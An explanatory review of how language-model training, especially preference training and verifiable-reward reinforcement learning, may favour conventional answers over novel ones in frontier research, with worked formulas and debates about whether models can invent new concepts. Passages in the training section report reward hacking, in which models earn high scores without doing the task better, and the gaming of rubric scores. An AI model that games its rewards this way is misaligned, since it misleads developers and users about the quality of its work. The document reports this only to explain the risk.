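# How well general-purpose language models handle frontier research, and whether their training favours conventional answers

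## How language models are trained and what counts as a new answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time, computing each piece from the text before it. Developers fit the model to a very large collection of existing writing, then adjust it using example answers, judgments of which answers people prefer, and problems whose answers a program can check. These models answer questions in almost every subject, and scientists and mathematicians now also ask them questions that nobody has answered.

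That last use raises a doubt about the method. Training a model on what people have already written and what they approve of may lead it to favour conventional answers, meaning those that resemble existing writing and are probable after training on text alone. This would do little harm where the accepted answer is right, but at the frontier of research the accepted answer is sometimes wrong or doesn't exist. Whether training has this effect, and how strongly, depends on which part of training is considered and what counts as a new answer.

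### A model as a distribution over answers

Suppose a microbiologist asks why one species of soil bacterium survives months of drought that kill its close relatives. (The species and the figures about it below are invented.) A language model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than retrieving a single stored reply. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write this as π(y|x), the probability of response y given prompt x.

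Any exact wording has a tiny probability, so it is more useful to add up the probabilities of all wordings that make the same claim. Over a hundred tries, the model might name a protective sugar 80 times, a thicker cell wall 15 times and a DNA-repair enzyme four times, leaving one reply for something no textbook mentions. The microbiologist who asks once will probably read about the sugar, while someone who asks a hundred times has about a 63% chance of seeing a reply whose probability is 1%. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, is based on the same arithmetic. Because the probabilities must sum to one, any training that makes some answers more likely makes others less likely.

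### The stages of training

Training begins with text prediction. The program receives a passage and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The less probability it gave to the token that came next, the more it is corrected. The result is a base model. This stage takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage, and whose data and code were released for every stage.

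Training on text prediction rewards a model for matching what people have written. If 80 of every 100 passages on how bacteria survive drought name a sugar, a base model that assigns the sugar a probability of about 80% will predict those passages better than one that assigns it 20%, regardless of how a particular species survives. If the prompt says that the species lacks the gene for the sugar, other continuations become probable, so which answer is conventional depends on how the question is put. A base model may also continue with more questions, as in an exam paper, instead of answering.

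All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For the microbiologist's question, the example might name the most likely mechanism, admit some uncertainty and propose an experiment. Fine-tuning still corrects the model token by token, but on chosen replies instead of general text. It gives no credit for an equally good reply that differs from the example.

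Preference training uses comparisons instead of examples. A rater sees two replies, one about the sugar and one proposing, say, that an old virus lodged in the bacterium's genome switches on a protective gene, and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, described by Raheja and Pochhi, in which the chance that a rater prefers one reply depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means a chance of about 88%. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more probable, usually with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves further from its starting version. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes less compute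 because it adjusts the model directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Nobody knows why the bacterium survives, so a rater can reward an explanation for being clear, complete and plausible, but not for being true. If raters also prefer familiar text when answers are equally correct (a typicality bias), the reward model will learn that preference too.

However, the feedback often doesn't come from humans. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of replies, with another of the company's language models as the judge. Ettinger and colleagues built the preference data for their reasoning model without a judge. They took the preferred reply from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family, so that the comparison reflected a difference in ability more than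 anyone's taste.

The remaining stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic test decides whether an answer is right. The microbiologist's full question can't be checked this way, but part of it might be, such as how many of a million dried cells are alive after thirty days if half the survivors die every five days. A program can compare the model's answer with the correct one, 15,625. If the answer is code, the program runs a set of tests on it.

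*DeepSeek-R1* shows how marking answers right or wrong can train a model. The model makes 16 attempts at a question. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right ones more probable. The intermediate reasoning can take any course, because the reward depends only on the answer (and, in this case, on whether the reply follows the required format). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, notes that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the group contributes nothing to training.

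DeepSeek deliberately avoided using reward models on its reasoning problems because of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores without doing the task better. Many other questions have no automatic test, and developers increasingly use rubrics for these, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes. The criteria for the drought question might be that the reply names a mechanism and proposes an experiment with a control. An LLM judge, a language model that rates answers, checks the reply against each criterion. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a separate test of the final answer, so that a reply cannot make up for a wrong conclusion by meeting the other criteria. But that test needs a reference answer, and an open question has none, so the rubric measures whether a reply looks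 like good science. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats rubric scores as proxies that models can game, like other proxies.

Developers do not always follow this order or include every stage. According to *What Broke & Why*, those who work on checkable tasks often skip preference training. DeepSeek used both kinds of reward, but added the preference-based one only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the public knows little about how the most advanced commercial models are developed. Anyone who attributes a behaviour of such a model to one particular stage is therefore usually inferring from smaller or more open models.

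### Variety, novelty, correctness and importance

People who complain that a model is "unoriginal" may mean that it gives the same answer each time, that its answers are already in print, or that its answers are new but trivial. These problems can occur separately, and fixing one may not help with another.

Variety is a property of a set of answers. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) measures it by converting each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distance between every pair. Ten replies to the microbiologist that name ten different textbook mechanisms have plenty of variety, but they have no other merit if the microbiologist has already excluded all ten and none would matter much beyond this one species.

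An answer is novel if it differs from what has already been published. A model that always answered that a bacterium lives on moonlight would be giving a novel answer, because nobody has published that idea, even though it is wrong. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) reports that researchers often measure novelty as distance from existing knowledge, for instance from the most similar published abstracts. Other researchers measure something closer to surprise. One measure in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) is how improbable an idea's wording is according to a language model, given the problem the idea responds to.

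A new claim need not be surprising. If a sugar protects nine species in a genus, the most conventional guess is that it also protects the tenth, and that may still be an unpublished fact. A model with a strong leaning towards conventional answers could therefore produce new results, as long as existing work made them likely. An old claim can also be improbable if it appears in only one obscure paper. Whether a result counts as new also depends on the date of the work it is compared with. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests training a model only on mathematics up to a chosen time and comparing its discoveries with what people found afterwards. Such a model's results could be new relative to everything it had read but already known to mathematicians today.

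A correct answer can be worth very little. For example, "The bacterium survives because its cells withstand the loss of water" is true but uninformative and already familiar. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples from running an AI system on problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and a public database listed as open. Some of the system's solutions were valid for the problem as written but not for the one Erdős meant, and the misreading often made the problem trivial. The system solved another problem correctly, but an offhand remark in a 1981 paper turned out to have already settled it.

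An answer's importance is how much would follow if it were right. Suppose a model always replies that the bacterium passes its resistance on to any crop in the same soil, a claim that another laboratory once published and field trials refuted. The reply is not varied, new or true, but it is important because farming would change if it were right. No automatic procedure determines how important an answer is. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) propose rating mathematical results made with AI from 0, fit for a student exercise, to 4, a landmark of generational importance. They use a separate scale for how much of the work the AI did, and hold that only experts in the particular field can rate importance. They note that even when a formal proof establishes that a result is correct, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it is a major advance or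 trivial.

### Checkers, and three meanings of "little prior data"

The stages of training differ most in how answers are judged to be good, and researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a model's proposals. A checker is a procedure that decides whether an answer is right without relying on opinion, such as a program that verifies proofs, a recomputation or an experiment. LLM judges and panels of scientists are not checkers in this sense, because their verdicts are opinions.

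Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Wei gives the example of a sudoku in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, which is slow to fill in but quick to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Scientific hypotheses are often much harder to check than to propose. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years. Wei conjectures that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and lists five things that help: people agree on what a good answer is, each check takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the results have little noise, and answers can be graded by how good they are instead of only passed or failed.

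Checkers also differ in which problems they can be used on. An answer key works only for problems that someone has already solved, while a proof verifier works just as well on a statement nobody has proved, and a laboratory can test a mechanism nobody has suggested before. This difference matters more than speed for frontier research, because a checker that doesn't need a known answer can be used both to train a model and to test what it later proposes.

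The common remark that models do badly where there is "little prior data" can mean three things. It can mean that few texts exist on the subject, so the model had little to learn from when it was trained to predict text. It can mean that nobody has published the answer, even if people have written a lot about the subject. Or it can mean that there is no checker to separate right answers from plausible wrong ones, either during training or when someone uses the model.

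A famous unsolved problem in number theory has a large literature, and software can reliably check a proof written in formal language, but no answer has been published. For the grammar of a language with a few hundred speakers, a single published description may answer the question, with almost no other text available. Much has been written about what people should eat, and many answers have been published, but there is no quick way to find out which are right. The drought question has all three difficulties in a milder form. There are few papers on the species, none explains its survival, and testing an answer by deleting the suspected gene, drying the cells and counting the survivors is possible but slow. A question may lack a published answer because everyone who tried it failed or because hardly anyone tried, so the lack of an answer doesn't show that the question is difficult.

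Several kinds of evidence bear on whether training favours conventional answers and how that affects research. Theoretical work derives from the training objective which answers should become more or less probable, and its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions about raters and rewards. Controlled experiments train the same model in different ways and compare the outputs, so they can isolate a cause, though usually in models smaller than the ones scientists use. Tests on unpublished problems measure how often a model answers correctly when it cannot have read the solution, but someone must be able to grade the answers, so the problems tend to fall slightly short of the frontier. Ratings by scientists record which ideas look new or promising before anybody has tried them. A reported discovery establishes that a model, or a larger system built around one, can reach a new and correct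 result at least once, but the report may leave out how many attempts failed. Studies of research output are the only evidence on how the range of research questions changes when thousands of people consult the same few models, but in these studies it is hardest to separate the models' effect from other changes in science.

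## What the training objective predicts about unusual answers

Preference training is designed to maximize an explicit objective. The standard form of this objective can be solved on paper, and the solution gives the probability of every answer under a perfectly trained model. However good an answer is, its probability in the solution still depends partly on its probability before this training, and raters who like familiar text increase the weight of that earlier probability.

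### From pairwise choices to a trained model

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each answer y has a score r(y), and the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If 51% of raters prefer answer 1, its score is 0.04 points ahead. The lead is 2.3 points if 91% prefer it, and 4.6 points if 99% do.

For a single prompt, let p(y) be the probability of answer y under the model before reinforcement learning and q(y) its probability afterwards. The objective is

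average reward under q − β × KL(q, p).

Here KL is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over the trained model's answers, where q(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give answer y. β sets the size of the penalty for a given KL. If a model always gave one answer that the starting model gave 1% of the time, its KL would be ln 100, or about 4.6. With β at 0.5 the penalty is 2.3 points, so the change raises the objective only if that answer scores more than 2.3 points above the starting model's average.

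The appendix of *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible q in a few lines. Imagine moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another. If the objective rises, q was not yet the best. At the best q, therefore, an extra sliver must be worth the same on every answer, and that worth is r(y) − β ln(q(y)/p(y)) − β. Setting it equal to a constant and rearranging gives ln q(y) = ln p(y) + r(y)/β + another constant, or

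q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows that the same formula also gives the model closest to the starting model among all those that reach a given average reward. The objective thus favours higher scores with as little change as possible. It does not reward covering the full range of good answers.

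### Raters who prefer familiar text

So far the score could be a pure measure of merit. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it isn't. They point to findings in psychology that people like what they have met before and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better. Their model of the reward is

r(y) = merit(y) + α ln p(y),

plus a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out. The probability p(y) comes from a base model and serves as a measure of how typical the text is. If α is positive, the more probable of two equally good answers gets the higher score.

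Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum adds a factor exp(α ln p(y)/β), which is the same as p(y) raised to the power α/β. It combines with the p(y) already there:

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(merit(y)/β).

An exponent above one exaggerates every difference in starting probability. This resembles sampling at a lower temperature, which makes a model's choices less random. The derivation assumes that preference training starts from the base model. Developers usually start from a fine-tuned model, in which case the formula contains the fine-tuned model's probability multiplied by the base model's probability to the power α/β. The bias still pushes in the same direction as long as the same answer is more probable under both models.

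Suppose, using invented values, that the starting model is asked how the soil bacterium survives drought and names the protective sugar 100 times as often as the old virus in the genome. Suppose also that the two explanations have equal merit and that α and β are both 0.5. Familiarity gives the sugar an extra 0.5 × ln 100, or 2.3 points, enough for raters to choose it ten times out of eleven. Training divides those 2.3 points by β to get 4.6, which multiplies the odds in favour of the sugar by exp(4.6), or 100. The odds therefore rise from 100:1 to 10,000:1. If these were the only two answers, the chance of seeing the virus explanation at least once in 100 tries would fall from 63% to about 1%.

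A better answer can overcome these odds, but it has to be much better:

| Merit advantage of the unusual answer | Odds, conventional to unusual, unbiased raters | Same odds, biased raters (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |
| 2.3 | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 4.6 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 1 |
| 6.9 | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 100 |

Without the bias, the unusual answer becomes as likely as the conventional one when its advantage is about 2.3, which means that 91% of unbiased raters would prefer it. With the bias, the advantage has to be about 4.6, which means that 99% of unbiased raters would prefer it.

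In general, the advantage needed is (α + β) times the logarithm of the starting odds. Weakening the KL penalty reduces β and so lowers this threshold, but never below α times the logarithm, which is again 2.3 in the example. No setting of the penalty removes the bias, because the bias is part of the reward. A weaker penalty also makes an unusual answer less likely relative to a conventional answer of equal merit, because the exponent 1 + α/β rises as β falls.

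### Evidence that raters have this bias

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a public collection of rated replies. One language model wrote four replies to each of about 10,000 prompts, many of them requests to summarise, rewrite or classify a text. About 200 contractors in the United States scored the replies from 0 to 4 for correctness, helpfulness and three other qualities.

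Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs from these replies, matching replies that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Within these pairs, the reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to have the higher helpfulness score. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in probability to one above it raised a reply's chance of having the higher helpfulness score by 17 to 19 percentage points. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and statistically adjusted for correctness, α was between 0.46 and 0.49.

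This is good evidence that raters of everyday chat replies favour probable wording beyond what correctness explains, but weaker evidence that they favour it because it is familiar. Replies with the same correctness score can differ in clarity, and Wang and colleagues found that coherence correlates with helpfulness at 0.63. They also used low perplexity, meaning high probability under a base model, as their automatic measure of coherence. Some of α may therefore reflect a reasonable preference for clear prose.

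The estimate also can't go straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For two replies of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 on the first scale equals 0.0057 on the second. The exponent is then only 1.01 if β is 0.5, so the bias hardly matters, but 6.7 if β is 0.001, which makes the bias very strong. Both exponents assume that the reward model uses the same scale of merit as the fit. The data are therefore much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, and the α of 0.5 in the worked example is not estimated from them.

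These data are even further removed from frontier science. A contractor can check a summary against its source text, but nobody can give two rival explanations of an unexplained result the same correctness score. The replies also contained few surprises because Wang and colleagues generated them with a setting that, at each step, considers only the most probable tokens, enough to make up 80% of the total probability. The test also measured how typical the wording was, whereas a scientist would care about the claim, so a radical hypothesis in standard academic prose could score as quite typical. Finding out whether scientists prefer probable ideas would require ratings from scientists themselves.

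Zhang and colleagues checked four more preference datasets against five base models. The preferred reply was the more probable one in about 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The replies in each pair were not matched for correctness, so some of the excess over 50% may come from better answers being more probable. In one dataset, the preferences came from GPT-4, not people.

Evidence is mixed on whether LLM judges share the bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite earlier work in which LLM judges gave higher scores than people did to text the judges found easy to predict. They followed two small model families through post-training and had the model from each stage judge pairs of very short stories. One family's base model favoured the more predictable story by about 2.5 percentage points on an average pair, and the other family's did not. By the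 best estimate, post-training increased the preference for predictable stories by less than one point in every trained judge. With only ten story prompts, however, the data can't rule out that the first family's preference doubled. The result gives little support, at least in fiction, to the idea that each generation of judges passes on a stronger preference for convention than the last.

More data would not remove a bias that raters really have. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward model would preserve the bias, because it would accurately reflect the raters' biased choices.

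### Concentration without biased raters

A model can lose variety in its answers even if raters have no preference for familiar ones. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, before Zhang and colleagues proposed the typicality model. They first considered training without a KL penalty. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the model that maximises reward always gives the first answer.

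The penalty prevents this, but it carries over the starting model's biases. With β equal to 1, the trained model's odds between two answers are the starting odds multiplied by the raters' odds. Suppose the starting model gives the sugar odds of 99 to 1 over the virus, while 70% of raters prefer the virus. The trained model will still give the sugar odds of about 42 to 1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this *preference collapse*, in which some people's preferences have almost no effect on the trained model because the starting model gave the answers they prefer almost no probability. It happens even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly.

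In practice, when they drew pairs of replies from two small models, they found that the starting model usually put nearly all the probability on one reply, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each additional token multiplies the reply's probability by a number below one. That explanation would make the problem less serious for research questions, because a claim can be worded in many ways, and a long-winded version may be improbable even when the claim itself is not.

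Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability across answers, so that the optimal model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it. Their practical version kept some of the penalty to avoid garbled text, and reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41% in the two models tested. This suits questions of taste or opinion, but on a factual question the model's answers would reflect each explanation's popularity with raters rather than the evidence for it.

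GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine whether the same optimum contains many good answers or few. If two answers start out equally probable, the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other at the optimum are exp(reward gap/β). With β at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 gives odds above 10⁴³ to 1. If a reward model scored one sound explanation 0.1 above another, a model at the optimum would therefore practically never give the second.

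If several answers earn the same reward, as right answers do when a program marks them, the exponential factors cancel in the ratio of their probabilities. At the optimum, a right answer that started 15 times as probable as another is still 15 times as probable, whatever the value of β. The objective therefore keeps all the equally rewarded answers, although the paper's title might suggest that it keeps only one. GX-Chen and colleagues still count the unchanged imbalance as a failure of diversity, because they require every high-reward answer to have a high probability. A correct but unusual approach may become more common as wrong answers disappear, but it doesn't become more probable relative to conventional right answers.

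Their correction, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), follows from the formula. Two answers end up equally probable if the one that started out rarer has a reward advantage of β times the logarithm of the starting odds. MARA supplies that advantage. It takes a batch of the model's answers, picks out those whose reward exceeds a threshold, and finds the one that was most probable under the starting model. Every other answer above the threshold then gets that answer's reward plus a bonus, which is larger the rarer the answer was under the starting model. In the drought example, if both explanations passed the threshold, the virus explanation would get a bonus of 2.3 and the odds would become even.

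GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a deliberately trivial task, in which a three-billion-parameter model earned a reward for printing either 1 or 2. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up printing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured at the start. In many runs with MARA, the model printed both numbers about equally often and still followed the required format. In a drug-design task, MARA found a slightly larger number of distinct high-scoring molecules than a leading method did with the same number of evaluations, though their structural diversity was about the same.

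MARA depends on an accurate reward. An automatic test can confirm that a rare answer deserves its bonus, but a reward model trained on preferences may mistakenly score a bad one above the threshold, and MARA will then promote it. If the reward model has a typicality bias, good unusual answers may also fall below the threshold and get no bonus. MARA also cannot help an answer that never appears in a batch.

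### Where the formula stops applying

The typicality bias matters mainly when answers have similar measured merit. When a program scores a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.001, the formula multiplies the right answer's odds by exp(1,000), or about 10⁴³⁴. This outweighs any plausible initial advantage of a conventional wrong answer, and the program's scores do not favour familiar text. The theory therefore does not predict that models will miss unusual solutions to checkable problems, provided that the model finds such a solution at least once during training. It predicts a preference for conventional answers most strongly where merit is hard to judge. If raters cannot tell a true explanation from a false one, both get about the same score, and which one the model gives depends on their starting probability and familiarity.

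Real training also doesn't reach the optimum. Stopping early keeps the model closer to the starting one, which, as Xiao and colleagues note, reduces the bias they describe but doesn't remove it. Other features of training have the opposite effect and can leave a model more concentrated than the optimum.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show how training can favour answers that are already common. In an idealised version of training on reward alone, the logarithm of the odds between two answers changes at the rate q₁a₁ − q₂a₂, where q is an answer's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Suppose one right answer has a probability of 8%, another has 2%, and all other answers are wrong. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.1 and a is 0.9 for both right answers.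 Then q₁a₁ is 0.072 and q₂a₂ is 0.018, so the odds shift further towards the more common answer although the rewards are equal. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under this objective. That seems too strong for equally rewarded answers, because a falls to zero once the model is always right, and the odds then stop changing. A KL penalty also counteracts the shift.

Sampling adds to the effect. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) studies training on checkable problems with no KL penalty, where a model gets the same reward for always giving one right answer as for using all of them. If training draws 16 attempts at a problem, a right answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 2% of batches. In the other batches it gets no reinforcement and loses probability to the right answers that do appear. In a small simulation with three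 right answers, nearly all the probability ended up on whichever had been the most probable at the start. When the three started out equally probable, which one came to dominate was random. On this account, conventional answers come to dominate because they usually start out more probable, not because training favours them for being conventional.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, likewise trace the concentration to the course of training and not to the equal rewards. They also gave seven leading models problems with as many as 355 distinct solutions, and the models' answers were so repetitive that they amounted to fewer than 1.5 equally common solutions per problem. That matches the theory, but since it is a measurement of finished models, it can't show which stage of training was responsible.

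A narrower spread of answers isn't always a loss, however. A model can lose variety by giving fewer wrong answers or by giving fewer different right ones, and *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) counts only the second as diversity collapse. Post-training doesn't always narrow the output, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that a model's answers can be less varied or more varied than the answers it is meant to match, depending on the model and the data, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both problems.

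## Arguments that models trained on text cannot invent new concepts

The mathematics of preference training predicts that unusual answers will become rarer, but does not rule them out. The Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy, the sociologist Harry Collins and the computer scientist Richard Sutton each go further, arguing that a model that learns only from existing text cannot make some discoveries, however often it is sampled. Zahavy and Collins accept that computers can solve very hard problems inside a fixed framework, so the famous open problems that models solved in 2026 don't show whether they are right.

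### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Deduction goes from a rule (cells that contain a protective sugar survive drying) and a case (this bacterium contains the sugar) to a result (it survives drying). Induction goes from many cases and results to the rule. Abduction goes from a surprising result to a case, or a new rule, that would explain it.

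Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction, because training on text is a form of statistical compression, and are quickly mastering deduction, because they can prove theorems. In his view, neither could have produced general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Induction needs data that the old theory gets wrong, and Newton's theory got almost everything right. Its one known failure was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet they called Vulcan. Deduction needs axioms, and nobody yet had the axioms for general relativity. Einstein used abduction. He imagined a person falling from a roof, realized that the person would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same (the equivalence principle). Zahavy argues that this took a simulated bodily experience, which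 a model trained on words doesn't have.

Zahavy concedes that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the equations, and that an AI searching the literature for inconsistencies could notice that a constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time.

The premise that models lack abduction is too broad. Supposing that a bacterium survives because it contains the sugar is abduction in Peirce's sense, and a model does this whenever it answers the microbiologist's question. Zahavy needs the narrower claim that models can't supply a new rule. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) cites some evidence for that claim. In a test by Sun and Saparov, models found simple explanations for observations in small invented worlds but did much worse as the worlds became more complex, even after training on checkable problems. The paper also describes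 Floridi and colleagues' view that models only appear to perform abduction because their training text is full of finished explanations. That may be true of how models work, but a researcher can still use a correct new rule that a model produces.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the leap into four steps and tests the first two: abandoning a default answer that stated constraints rule out, and then finding a correct one. Several models did both. But the experimenters supplied the constraints, whereas Einstein had to work out which constraints a new theory should satisfy. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls Zahavy's limit debated because Google's AI system Co-Scientist has generated hypotheses, and selected predictions from them held up in the laboratory. Those successes are evidence against a general inability to form hypotheses, but a confirmed hypothesis need not involve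 a new axiom.

### Einstein's evidence, and whether he needed a body

Einstein had evidence for the equivalence principle in 1907, although Zahavy is right that no failed prediction pushed him towards it. Experiments had confirmed with great precision that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, and Newton's theory didn't explain why. In a passage that Zahavy quotes, Einstein wrote that the idea of a falling observer gave this "uncommonly peculiar experimental law" a deep physical meaning. So the principle explained a known regularity that others had stopped asking about.

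Mercury's orbit also mattered more than Zahavy's conclusion suggests. According to the paper's timeline, Einstein knew in the summer of 1915 that his draft theory failed to explain it. A week before he presented the final equations, he announced that the revised theory did explain it. Data helped him reject one version of the theory and trust another, though they didn't suggest the original idea.

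The claim that an AI would have had no error to learn from holds for a program fitted to planetary positions, but a language model learns from what physicists write. Physicists of the time wrote about the clash between Newton's force at a distance and the newer theory of electromagnetic fields, so their dissatisfaction would be in the training text even though the astronomical tables were almost perfect.

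Still, data alone seldom determine a new theory. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of an 1887 experiment that failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium then thought to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and explained the result by proposing that moving objects shorten. Programs can go wrong in a similar way. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on whether AI can make an Einstein-style breakthrough, describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues. They gave an orbital-mechanics model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law, and the model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each one.

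Embodiment is the weakest premise. Balani and Panda point to Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in discrete units, without imagining any bodily sensation. They also cite Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory and treating a particle as the carrier of gravity. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had quantum field theory in 1911 and Feynman already knew the result he was aiming for. Finally, they relay Farmer's suggestion that the equivalence principle may be a case of recognising that two separately described quantities are the same, which a diagram can reveal without any physical interaction.

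Balani and Panda instead think that a system abandons a rule only if being wrong has harmful physical consequences for it, and that a language model faces none. Their main example, Planck, is doubtful. They write that he had no dataset to compress and acted because classical theory predicted infinite energy, but 张 relates that he already had a formula that agreed well with experiment and kept looking for the explanation behind it. Even if such consequences explain why Planck persisted, that doesn't show that a system that doesn't face them can't write down the same hypothesis.

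### Collins on language and communities

OpenAI reported that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A few days later, Collins argued in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that such successes don't carry over to science in general. A computer can discover things no human has found when it works in a closed space, with clean data or fixed rules. Collins counts chess, mathematics and protein folding as closed spaces, along with "hypernormal" sciences such as molecular biology, where researchers agree about the entities involved and lack only the resources to work through them. Much other research consists of deciding what to look for and what counts as a result. Collins holds that the ability to make these decisions belongs to groups of people, as English belongs to a society of English speakers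 rather than any one brain. Discovery in an unsettled field therefore needs a community that invents language for problems nobody foresaw, and a model doesn't belong to such a community.

Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that new science begins in talk among small groups of experts. Much of what these experts know is tacit, meaning that they act on it without having put it into words. For example, early builders of one type of carbon dioxide laser followed the circuit diagrams but built lasers that didn't work, because one electrical lead was too long. Those who had spent time with a successful group were likely to copy its odd arrangement, a heavy capacitor mounted upside down above the electrode, which happened to keep the lead short. They could do this without understanding why it mattered. A model trained only on the diagrams would have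 missed the need for a short lead. Similarly, no statistical patterns in written text favour a new idea at first, so Collins and Thorne expect a system built on those patterns to rule it out.

The laser example shows a real limit on capability, because a model can't read what nobody has written. It might still work out the importance of the lead from the physics, and recordings of laboratory talk could fill some of the gap. Collins and Thorne themselves imagine placing a model in an expert community, but they think it would still lack the general apprenticeship in physics that its human members have had. The argument that a model can't innovate because the relevant statistics are missing is weaker. A model gives some probability to sentences that nobody has ever written, and a prompt that describes an anomaly can raise that probability.

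Some of Collins's evidence is about social standing rather than command of a field's language. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper attacking their standard detector design. They chose not to study it because they had never heard of the author or the journal and it looked like a typical crank paper. On LSE Blogs, Collins tells a similar story about Joe Weber, the pioneer of the field, whose 1996 paper would have deserved a Nobel Prize if its finding were true. Collins asked around for weeks and couldn't find a colleague who had read it. Weber could certainly speak the field's language, but he had lost credibility. If a discovery is whatever a community has accepted, neither a model without standing nor an ignored physicist can make one. A respected scientist who took up the model's idea would remove the obstacle.

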